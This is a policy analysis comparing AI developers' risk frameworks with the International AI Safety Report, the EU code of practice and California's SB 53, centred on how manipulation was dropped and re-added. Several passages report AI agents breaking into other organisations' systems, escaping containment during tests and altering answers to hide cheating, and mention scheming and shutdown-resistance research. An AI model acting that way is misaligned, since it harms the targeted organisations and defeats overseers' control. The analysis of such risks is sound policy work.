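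| Loss of control | Research Categories only | partly, through its AI research threshold | tracked, as misalignment |
| Labour market | not in framework | not in framework | not in framework |
| Human autonomy | not in framework | not in framework | not in framework |

A company may still work on a hazard that its framework leaves out. OpenAI, for example, has measured how many of its users seem emotionally attached to ChatGPT.

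All the overlap is under malicious use and loss of control, and even there it is incomplete. Biological and chemical weapons are the only hazards that all three companies fully track. Coverage of loss of control has since grown, because Anthropic gave sabotage its own threshold in February 2026 and OpenAI included loss of control in the framework it wrote for regulators in May.

Severity explains which hazards the three companies track better than the quality of the evidence does. None of them tracks harm from AI-generated media, although Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence for it robust. All three had at least begun to address loss of control, where the evidence comes largely from laboratory studies and theory. More proof that AI-assisted scams happen would not get them onto the list of tracked hazards. If a typical scam cost its victim $5,000, criminals would need 20 million victims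 to cause $100 billion in losses, roughly the scale of harm that OpenAI's framework covers.

The catalogue, in turn, lacks entries for two hazards that developers had already considered serious enough to track. All three companies track the automation of AI research, which has no separate entry, although Bengio and colleagues discuss it as a possible future capability and as something that could hasten loss of control. The catalogue also has no entry for nuclear or radiological weapons, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind then tracked as part of CBRN. A regulator that used the catalogue as a checklist would therefore miss both hazards.

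### From thirteen hazards to eight

The first edition listed 13 hazards, more than the second. Six of them have no section of their own in the second edition: bias, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Part of the entry on market concentration, about many services depending on a few models, moved to a chapter on the difficulties of managing risk. Human autonomy is the only new entry. The second edition also broadened "manipulation of public opinion" into "influence and manipulation", which covers harm to individual users as well as to politics.

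Two shorter updates came out between the editions, because Bengio thought the field was moving too fast for an annual report. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, October 2025), concentrated on new capabilities and what they meant for a few existing hazards, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and human oversight of AI. The second covered risk management and technical safeguards, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

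Bengio writes in his foreword to the 2026 edition that, after extensive consultation, the team narrowed the report's scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high and careful analysis may be most useful. He also wanted the report to complement a new United Nations scientific panel, which he co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported in July that the panel's first findings covered seven domains, including human rights, democracy, child safety and the environment.

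This division of labour is sensible, but it brought the catalogue closer to developers' lists without any developer changing its list. Together, the three companies in the table tracked four of the eight hazards in the new catalogue (50%). The same frameworks would have covered four of the 13 in the old one (31%). The share rose because the report removed six hazards that none of the three tracked. The catalogue is now narrower on bias than some companies' frameworks, since Nvidia's covers unlawful discrimination at scale and Cohere's covers illegal discriminatory outcomes.

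### The direction of influence

The report came too late to explain most of the overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic published their first lists in 2023, before the interim version came out. The report more plausibly influenced Google DeepMind, which reviewed the January 2025 edition. That edition had entries for both loss of control and manipulation, and Google DeepMind added deceptive alignment to its framework the next month and harmful manipulation later that year. But Apollo's experiments explain the section on deceptive alignment at least as well. As a reviewer, Google DeepMind also knew what the report would contain before the public did, so any influence may have begun before publication.

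The report uses evidence from developers and evaluators. Its section on loss of control draws on Apollo's study of scheming. The 2026 edition relies on Anthropic's small trial of Claude Opus 4 for its finding that AI can substantially help people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues say that larger studies are needed to confirm such results. Still, a policymaker who read both the report and Anthropic's own account might mistake them for independent evidence, when both depend on the same trial.

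### The value of a catalogue without duties

The report makes no recommendations, so a developer can agree with all of it and still leave its own framework unchanged. Bengio and colleagues come closest to criticising developers' lists when they observe that some prominent risks, such as unlawful surveillance and fake intimate imagery, "receive less emphasis", but they don't say that any company should add them.

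The International AI Safety Report's discussion of manipulation shows how little this kind of description constrains a company. In one experiment, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system, compared with 9 points after talking to another person. Another study suggests that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model makes it about 1.8 points more persuasive. A company could cite these results as a reason to track manipulation, or it could cite the finding that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated and conclude that the danger is still hypothetical. Both would be fair uses of the report, which sets no threshold for deciding between them.

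The case for the report is that it lets people who disagree about policy argue from the same evidence. Each section on a hazard ends with the gaps in that evidence and the difficulties for policymakers, which is more useful than a list of hazards alone. For loss of control, the gaps include a lack of detailed threat models, much the same problem that led OpenAI to keep autonomous replication off its tracked list. A researcher who wanted to change a developer's mind could start with that gap. The report also gives officials in smaller countries a competent summary that they would struggle to produce themselves. Fewer governments might have nominated anyone if the report had recommended policies.

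On balance, this case is stronger for governments than for developers. The largest companies already employ specialists in these hazards and hold evidence that the report's writers can't see. A government can turn a descriptive list of hazards into a legal duty, and some nominees are well placed to help. The EU's nominee for the first edition, for example, worked at the European AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models.

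*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first edition, praises the report's conclusions as informative but objects that the report deals mainly with technical ways to reduce risk. The response also argues that reliability and safety are related but different. Bengio and colleagues define a reliable system as one that works as its developer or user intends. By that definition, a model that helped a fraudster exactly as instructed would be reliable, and so would a screening tool that did what a prejudiced employer wanted.

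The second edition partly answers this criticism. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) excluded political, legal and social measures, although it called them "equally important". The 2026 edition covers a wider range of responses than its predecessor, with much more on company governance, new laws, whistleblower protection and ways to make society more resilient. However, it covers fewer kinds of harm.

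Its evidence has also aged quickly. The writers used research published before December 2025, so they missed the results of the Forum's laboratory trial with novices, which came out the same month as their report. They wrote that nobody had reported a real cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish, and that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two months later, the report's chair said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026) that AI agents had escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. The report's rules prevent it from urging action, but Bengio was speaking for himself and urged the Council to act.

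## The EU code of practice and its list of systemic risks

Unlike a scientific report, the EU's AI Act is legally binding. It requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to such models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations).

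The Act leaves much of the detail about which hazards a company must assess to a code of practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show some other way that it meets them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The people who wrote the code's list of risks therefore had a better chance than most outsiders of changing what developers assess.

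### The drafters and the participants

The Commission appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking to chair the drafting, which took nine months. They divided the work among four groups, which covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, reducing those risks by technical means, and governing them. Yoshua Bengio chaired the technical group while also leading the International AI Safety Report.

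Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part in the drafting process. They could comment on each draft, and the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) had a separate section for comments on the types of systemic risk. Unlike under the Seoul commitments, outsiders were asked directly which hazards belonged on the list.

Developers also met the chairs separately, in workshops for providers of general-purpose models. This was reasonable, since they would have to follow the code and knew which tests were feasible. But the workshops also let them argue about the list in a much smaller group than most participants had, and outsiders can't easily tell what they obtained.

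### How the list changed

The drafters published three drafts before the final text. The table shows what happened to each hazard on the first draft's main list.

| Hazard | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | main list | main list | main list | main list |
| Cyber offence | main list | main list | main list | main list |
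| Loss of control | main list | main list, as loss of human oversight | main list | main list |
| Manipulation | main list | main list | main list | main list |
| Automated AI research | main list | part of loss of human oversight | part of loss of control | part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | main list | main list | optional list | an example to consider |

In December, automated AI research stopped being a separate entry on the list, but companies still had to consider it as a way people could lose control of AI. The more important change came in March, when the third draft put discrimination on an optional list that also included privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without the subject's consent.

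*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, explains how little the draft's optional list required of companies. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) Companies had to consider the hazards on this list only where they were reasonably foreseeable, and had to select them for assessment only if they were specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Companies also had to define an unacceptable level of risk only for hazards on the main list. The draft required outside assessors, but they would examine only the risks that the company had identified and did not have to check whether it had missed any.

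The drafters acknowledged that the optional hazards were serious but thought they were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They also argued that harm to people's rights arises more clearly from the finished systems that other companies build with a model. An employer that uses a model to screen applicants, for example, decides what the model does and whose careers it affects.

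The drafters also had a practical reason. *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter that attacked the draft, quotes them explaining that they wanted to make compliance easy by adopting an approach "many companies are already using". This is unusually direct evidence that developers' existing frameworks influenced the code. However, the drafters departed from the companies' practice by keeping manipulation on the main list when few developers tracked it and OpenAI was about to drop it.

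### The objections

The letter went to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology. Its signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, CDT's European office and the children's-rights group 5Rights Foundation. They wrote that the draft had replaced an investigation into risks with "an optional risk selection process". They also said existing frameworks were not a suitable model, because by their count only one of the frameworks the drafters had cited tried to deal meaningfully with human rights and child abuse content.

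Several of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act, from parties of the left and right, sided with the letter's signatories. In March 2025 they complained to Virkkunen that they had never meant the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy to be voluntary. In their view, the drafters had confused whether a model is powerful enough for the systemic-risk rules to apply with which risks its provider must then assess. They thought capabilities were relevant to the first question, and that a covered provider had to assess rights risks along with the others.

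Both the letter and CDT's analysis used the International AI Safety Report as evidence. The letter quoted its statement that scams, abuse imagery and biased outputs are already well-established harms. CDT noted that the Act directs drafters to take account of international approaches, and that the report classes privacy and environmental damage as systemic risks. CDT's first point is stronger than its second, because the report uses "systemic" in a different sense from the Act, so its label doesn't settle whether a risk is systemic in EU law. Still, the argument shows how people who want to change a rule can use a report that lists risks without making recommendations.

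The critics got part of what they wanted in the final text. Discrimination and abuse imagery stayed off the main list, but companies could no longer dismiss them at the outset.

### What signatories must do

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the final text, includes the appendix on systemic risks. It specifies four that every signatory with a covered model must assess:

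- **CBRN** covers attacks and accidents. It includes making weapons easier for people to obtain as well as increasing the harm that attackers can achieve.
- **Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Among the possible causes are deception, self-replication and a model's autonomous work on new AI systems.
- **Cyber offence** covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure.
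- **Harmful manipulation** is the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, when it targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

For each of these four risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. OpenAI's published framework for regulators has no tiers for manipulation, so it appears not to meet this requirement.

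The code also requires companies to search for further risks. A company begins with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a list of examples that includes major accidents, discrimination, privacy, mental health, the environment, economic security, concentration of power and abuse imagery. It then examines the nature and possible causes of each risk it has found and decides which are systemic.

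Suppose a company plans to sell a new model that many employers will use to screen job applications. Because non-discrimination is among the examples, the company has to consider it. It might look at past incidents, interview rejected applicants and examine how the model judges different groups. If an old model marks down the same applicants for the same reason, the company could conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and drop it. But that decision would be harder to defend if the new model can infer ethnicity from subtle features of a person's writing that the old one missed. Once the company identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it must test for it, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before selling the model.

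The code differs from OpenAI's criteria in two ways that matter for slower harms. If a company identifies a risk beyond the four the code lists, and measurable tiers don't suit that risk, the company may use other standards to judge whether it is acceptable. Under the code, speed and irreversibility make a risk more likely to count as systemic, but neither is required. A gradual loss of trust in elections could therefore qualify, although OpenAI's criteria exclude it.

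The code requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on a model. A company applies these tests itself, so it could consider all the examples and reject every one.

The code gives some outsiders a formal way to influence that judgement. Signatories must consider relevant information from the AI Office (the part of the Commission that oversees the rules), a Scientific Panel of independent experts, and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had criticised the Paris summit for abandoning the discussion of risk. If the panel published evidence that AI companions were damaging users' mental health, signatories would have to consider it when compiling their lists. They could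 still decide the risk was not systemic, but the AI Office could ask them to explain their decision.

### What the Act's definition supports

The code's three required characteristics come from the Act's definition of systemic risk. Under the Act, a systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale.

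The drafters relied on the first part of this definition and their critics on the second, but a risk has to satisfy both. The legislators know what they meant to agree, but their argument has a problem because the text they passed makes capability part of the definition of a risk, as well as a reason for covering a model. CDT objected that the drafters had added a second requirement for rights risks, but the Act seems to contain that requirement already.

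It is much less clear that rights risks always fail this test. The drafters' case is strongest for abuse imagery, because image generators far behind the frontier can produce it. Their case is weaker for discrimination. CDT cites research finding that larger models could become more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English even as they understood the dialect better. If so, some discrimination can get worse as models improve. An advanced agent could also cause harm because employers trust it with decisions they would never have left to an older model.

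The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but can't override its rules, also support the critics. Recital 110 gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of possible systemic risks. It would be odd for the legislators to name discrimination as an example and then adopt a definition that always excludes it.

The drafters' argument about downstream use has a different weakness. A biological attack also depends on what somebody does with a model after its release, yet the code requires the developer to assess that risk. Employers, however, can carry out a legal assessment, which terrorists won't do. It may therefore be sensible to rely mainly on employers to prevent discrimination in hiring, but only if they have a duty to prevent it and enough information to fulfil that duty.

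CDT found gaps on both points. The Act's rules for high-risk systems don't cover every product that contains an advanced model. Its fundamental rights impact assessment applies only to public authorities and some private organisations. Companies that build on a model don't have to be given the developer's information about bias in its training data, and they usually can't retrain the model themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

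Later events have supported each side on a different hazard. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the duty to carry out rights assessments will apply only from 2 December 2027, nearly two and a half years after the drafters left most of this work to downstream companies. On abuse imagery, lawmakers acted outside the code. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that an amending law bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or explicit content made without the subject's consent, from 2 December 2026. The ban goes further than requiring developers to assess a risk, but it takes effect almost 17 months after the code.

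On the whole, the Act's definition of systemic risk supports the drafters' use of capability as a filter, but it does not justify deciding in advance that risks to rights will not meet that test. The final text fits the Act better than the third draft did because it makes companies consider those risks one by one.

### Who signed

Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the first signatories. Anthropic and Cohere also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the list of risks, and must meet its transparency and copyright duties by other means.

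The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many frontier developers the code covers. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories by April 2026 but only 21 by September, after eight little-known firms disappeared from the list and one new firm appeared. Many of those that remain are too small for the systemic-risk rules to apply. The chairs wrote that they had drafted the safety chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the Act's computing threshold if the Commission didn't update it.

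Meta refused to sign the code, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". It is the only one of the Frontier Model Forum's six members to refuse. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. The Act still applies to any of these companies that offers a covered model in the EU, but a company that hasn't signed is not bound to assess the code's four specified risks as such and could argue that a different list of risks satisfies the Act.

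Civil-society groups had feared that the chairs were weakening the code to attract signatures. Meta refused to sign despite the concessions, but a stricter text might have lost other companies as well. Nine of the 20 companies that joined the Seoul commitments have signed at least the safety chapter. They include Mistral, which had published no framework under the Seoul pledge when SaferAI compared the signatories. Mistral will have to write one under the code for any model that poses systemic risk.

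### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the EU could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to address that risk. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, a spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme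 cases.

Those incidents have since received most of the public attention. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Virkkunen said in October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

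By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The British AI Security Institute had been studying this problem, but unlike the Commission it cannot demand answers about it.

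Constantin reports that lawyers think the accidents under inquiry may fall outside the AI Office's powers, because the Act exempts some research and testing and the agents were in tests when they escaped. The code has signatories assess risks throughout a model's development, but if the lawyers are right, the EU may be unable to enforce the code's protections against loss of control during testing.

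Staffing is another limit. The chairs had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, but the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have since asked EU leaders to use the full range of penalties and to check companies' claims independently. None of the questions made public so far concerns a risk that a company left off its list.

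### The missing fifth risk

No signatory appears to have publicly reported a systemic risk outside the code's four headings. OpenAI's framework for regulators lists only those four. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) covers the company's July explanation of how its work matches the code, but mentions no additional risk. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's published lists include automated AI research, which the code treats as part of loss of control.

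Cohere comes closest to an exception, because its framework covers illegal discriminatory outcomes. But Cohere published it in February 2025, when discrimination was still on the second draft's main list and the final procedure did not yet exist. The framework shows that a company can include such a hazard, not that the code caused one to do so.

A company may have assessed more risks than it has disclosed. Signatories send the AI Office their full frameworks and a report on each covered model, but they have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer could therefore have examined discrimination in detail and concluded that it was not systemic, or even that it was, without the public knowing. But companies are usually willing to publicise responsible behaviour, so if many had assessed a fifth risk, some public evidence would probably have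 appeared by now.

The search could identify more risks as evidence from ordinary use accumulates. In July the AI Office and the signatories discussed how information about models' real-world behaviour could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information is more likely than pre-release testing to reveal emotional dependence or bias. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, a separate body of companies and civil-society groups, has considered advising on AI companions. In November its members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT's European office as one of two co-chairs. This gives CDT, one of the organisations that lost the argument over the main list, a regular way to reach the people who enforce it.

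### California's different list

California defined the hazards in a statute, SB 53, rather than in a code of practice. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

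| | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | help with CBRN attacks, and CBRN accidents | expert-level help to create or release a CBRN weapon |
| Cyberattacks | help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks | attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | a model evades its developer's or user's control |
| Manipulation | included | not included |
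| Other crimes | no separate entry | acts by a model without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them |
| Further risks | companies must search for them | no equivalent search |
| Minimum harm | no fixed figure | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident |

The EU code and California's SB 53 use similar headings but differ greatly on cyberattacks. If a criminal directed a model through each stage of an attack on a hospital network, the attack could fall under the EU's definition but would not meet SB 53's cyber criterion, because a human supervised it. If AI agents carried out the same attack alone, it could fall under both, as long as the damage was large enough to meet California's threshold.

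SB 53 also excludes slow harms more firmly than the EU code does. A biased hiring tool might put millions of people out of work over a decade without causing a qualifying incident. But the narrower approach makes it easier for companies and officials to see which harms the statute covers. The EU's open-ended search could find a hazard that no legislator had anticipated, but only if companies carry it out honestly or the AI Office checks their work.

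OpenAI uses a single framework for the EU and California that combines their two lists. It includes harmful manipulation because of the EU and takes its minimum level of harm from California. Both laws name nuclear weapons, which probably explains why OpenAI and Anthropic still discuss nuclear risk in documents for regulators after removing it from the lists they track voluntarily. Legislators have had less effect on how OpenAI assesses nuclear risk, since the framework's upper CBRN tiers omit it.

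## How manipulation left and re-entered developers' lists

Manipulation is the best hazard for testing whether the EU code changed developers' lists. OpenAI stopped tracking it three months before the final code came out. Since then, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each listed it in some form.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework tracks persuasion |
| November 2024 | the first draft of the EU code lists manipulation |
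| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind revises its framework but adds no manipulation threshold |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion |
| 10 July 2025 | the final EU code lists harmful manipulation |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a threshold for harmful manipulation |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic announces a compliance framework without mentioning manipulation |
| May 2026 | OpenAI lists harmful manipulation in its framework for regulators |
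| 23 July 2026 | Anthropic describes its compliance framework as covering harmful manipulation |

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework set high thresholds for persuasion risk. A model was Critical if its content could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. In Mowshowitz's summary, a High model was roughly as persuasive as someone who could change opinion across a whole country. Under the rules at the time, OpenAI could not release a model while its risk was High, or keep training one while its risk was Critical.

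In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion altogether, without even making it a Research Category. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate accounts that ran influence operations. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, such as the state laws on tracing where content comes from that it was supporting in California and Florida. It wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, but did not specify which of the five it failed.

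Mowshowitz could find only one of OpenAI's criteria that would exclude persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He traces that requirement to Meta, whose framework OpenAI credits as a partial source for its criteria. If he is right, Meta, a competitor, had more influence than any other outsider on the removal of persuasion from OpenAI's list.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that a model that could convince almost anyone of anything could also convince people that nothing was wrong, and then nobody would try to reverse the harm. By contrast, the harm from a false story about an election looks reversible because journalists can correct it. His argument applies only to models far more persuasive than today's. He accepts that OpenAI and society can deal with milder persuasion in other ways, but he thinks the purpose of a framework is to watch for a dangerous capability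 before it arrives.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected other reactions for Fortune. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried that companies would give risks lower priority just as their models came close to posing them. An anonymous safety researcher defended OpenAI's reliance on terms of service as reasonable, partly because manipulation is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than a weapons attack. He has a point about the ambiguity, because a more persuasive model could also do some good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories.

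OpenAI's removal of manipulation looks like its own judgement. It came a month after the third draft of the EU code had kept manipulation among the risks that every signatory would have to assess. Critics did not change the company's mind, since it was still assessing its models against the same three categories in November 2026.

### Google DeepMind's reasons and their timing

Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding a threshold for manipulation. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the new threshold "builds on and operationalizes research we've done" into how generative AI manipulates people. They credited the update as a whole to collaborations with experts in industry, academia and government, the company's experience with earlier versions, and evolving best practice, and did not mention any law.

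Even so, the wording of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) suggests that the company had the EU code in mind. The framework uses the code's name for manipulation. It divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and a decision on acceptance, the same steps OpenAI later used in its framework for regulators. It also provides for a yearly check on whether it is suitable for managing "systemic risk", the EU's term. In their announcement, Flynn and colleagues described models that might interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them, which is almost exactly how the code defines loss of control. Google was also among the code's first signatories.

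The company's account could still be true, because it could have adapted the document to the code and also added manipulation for scientific reasons. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quoted a representative saying the company had already developed new tests of manipulation, including some with human participants. Google DeepMind would have struggled to design those tests in the ten weeks after the final code, so the work had probably begun earlier. But the drafts had listed manipulation since November 2024, which gave the company ten months' warning. The dates are consistent with either explanation, and both are probably partly true.

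A model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings that the company has identified, and if this would cause severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. Before releasing such a model, the company must produce a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company may take other companies' products into account. If a rival had already released an equally manipulative model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind could conclude that its own would add little risk.

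Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security against theft for these models, because the harm would develop more slowly than in other domains and society could defend itself. Mowshowitz inferred a similar reason for OpenAI's decision. OpenAI seems to have left the hazard out because the harm would be slow, so the two companies could agree on the facts and still have different lists.

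Manipulation's status has not advanced much since. In April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raised the security it recommends for manipulation to guard against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but it did the same for CBRN and cyberattacks. It also introduced lower thresholds for CBRN and misalignment to catch less extreme risks sooner, and gave misalignment, which had also been exploratory, a definite process. Manipulation got no lower threshold, and its definition and "exploratory" label stayed the same.

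### What the experiments measured

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) described the research behind the company's tests, which comprised nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance studies, a model tried to influence what people did in simulated investment scenarios, and in the health studies, it tried to change which dietary supplements they preferred.

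The researchers measured each person's attitudes and then randomly assigned people to one of three groups. One group had no contact with AI, another talked to a model that steered them without being explicitly told to manipulate, and the third talked to a model that was explicitly told to manipulate. Afterwards the researchers measured attitudes again and observed what people chose to do. They also counted the manipulative tactics in the transcripts, because how often a model uses such tactics may not match how often it succeeds.

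The models were most manipulative when the researchers told them to be. They were least effective on health, and success in one subject did not predict success in another. The last finding matters most for frameworks, because a company that found its model harmless in conversations about vitamins would have learned little about investments, and probably even less about elections. Google DeepMind's threshold covers only the settings that the company has identified as high-stakes, so its value depends on whether the company has chosen the right ones.

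The studies are weaker evidence about severe harm. King warns that behaviour in a controlled experiment does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere, and gives no figures for how much the models influenced people. The company is still looking for an ethical way to test manipulation on deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be easier to influence. On this evidence, a developer could reasonably decide either to track manipulation or to leave it to product rules.

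Google DeepMind published the materials for its studies in March 2026 so that other developers could repeat the studies. OpenAI may have found this impractical. Its 2025 framework relies heavily on automated tests that the company can run whenever it improves a model, whereas the studies needed an average of more than a thousand people each.

### The empty tier in OpenAI's framework for regulators

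Two months after King's announcement, OpenAI put manipulation back on a list of hazards. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the hazard as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other campaigns targeting public opinion or democratic processes. The definition's opening words closely follow the EU code. The framework is also meant to meet the requirements of California's law, which doesn't cover manipulation.

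The code is almost certainly why OpenAI's new document includes manipulation. A year earlier, OpenAI had decided that persuasion did not belong in its main framework, and it has not announced any change of mind. When it announced the new document, OpenAI wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. It presents that older framework as the place for practices that go beyond the law, but only the document it wrote to meet legal requirements includes manipulation.

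The new framework's chapter on risk tiers has a heading for manipulation but lists no tiers under it. OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three hazards, but is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess this one. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI wrote three tiers for loss of control, with examples, even though it describes most of them as exploratory.

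Google DeepMind had written in its framework that its threshold was exploratory, was "subject to further research", and "may be substantially changed over time". OpenAI uses the same phrases about its own tier. It seems to have read Google DeepMind's framework while drafting the entry and to have borrowed the caveat without adopting the threshold.

The lack of tiers for manipulation affects several of OpenAI's other promises. Before releasing a model, the company reviews the tiers for each hazard to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it has none to review for manipulation. It may also invite outsiders to stress-test the safeguards of a model approaching a new tier, but this provision can't apply to manipulation. An expert who believed a new model was dangerously manipulative would have no stated level to measure it against.

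OpenAI and Google DeepMind both call the hazard manipulation, but they have different threat models. OpenAI describes influence operations, which people run over weeks or months, often through many accounts. Its preference for monitoring after release makes sense for that threat, because the company can look for patterns that no test of the model alone would reveal. Monitoring protects less well when the harm happens within a conversation, as in Google DeepMind's threshold. If OpenAI's model talked thousands of users into ruinous investments, many of them would have lost their money by the time the company noticed.

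### Anthropic, which signed, and Meta, which refused

Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for manipulation. In August 2025, Anthropic described thresholds for CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research, and listed election integrity among the subjects it studied separately. In December it published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for California's law and "other regulatory requirements". Anthropic said the framework covered cyber offence, CBRN, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control.

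By 23 July 2026, Anthropic's public summary of its safety practices contained nearly the same sentence, with harmful manipulation added at the end. Anthropic may have added the hazard to the framework in the meantime, shortly before the EU gained the power to enforce its rules on 2 August. Or the framework may have included manipulation from the start, and Anthropic left it out of an announcement about California. Either way, the EU code is the most likely reason manipulation is listed. Anthropic writes in the summary that the framework has a tiered system for these risks, but doesn't explain there how manipulative a model would have to be to need stronger safeguards.

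Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends legislation on four catastrophic risks: biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic covers manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators, but not in its voluntary policy or its proposals for legislation.

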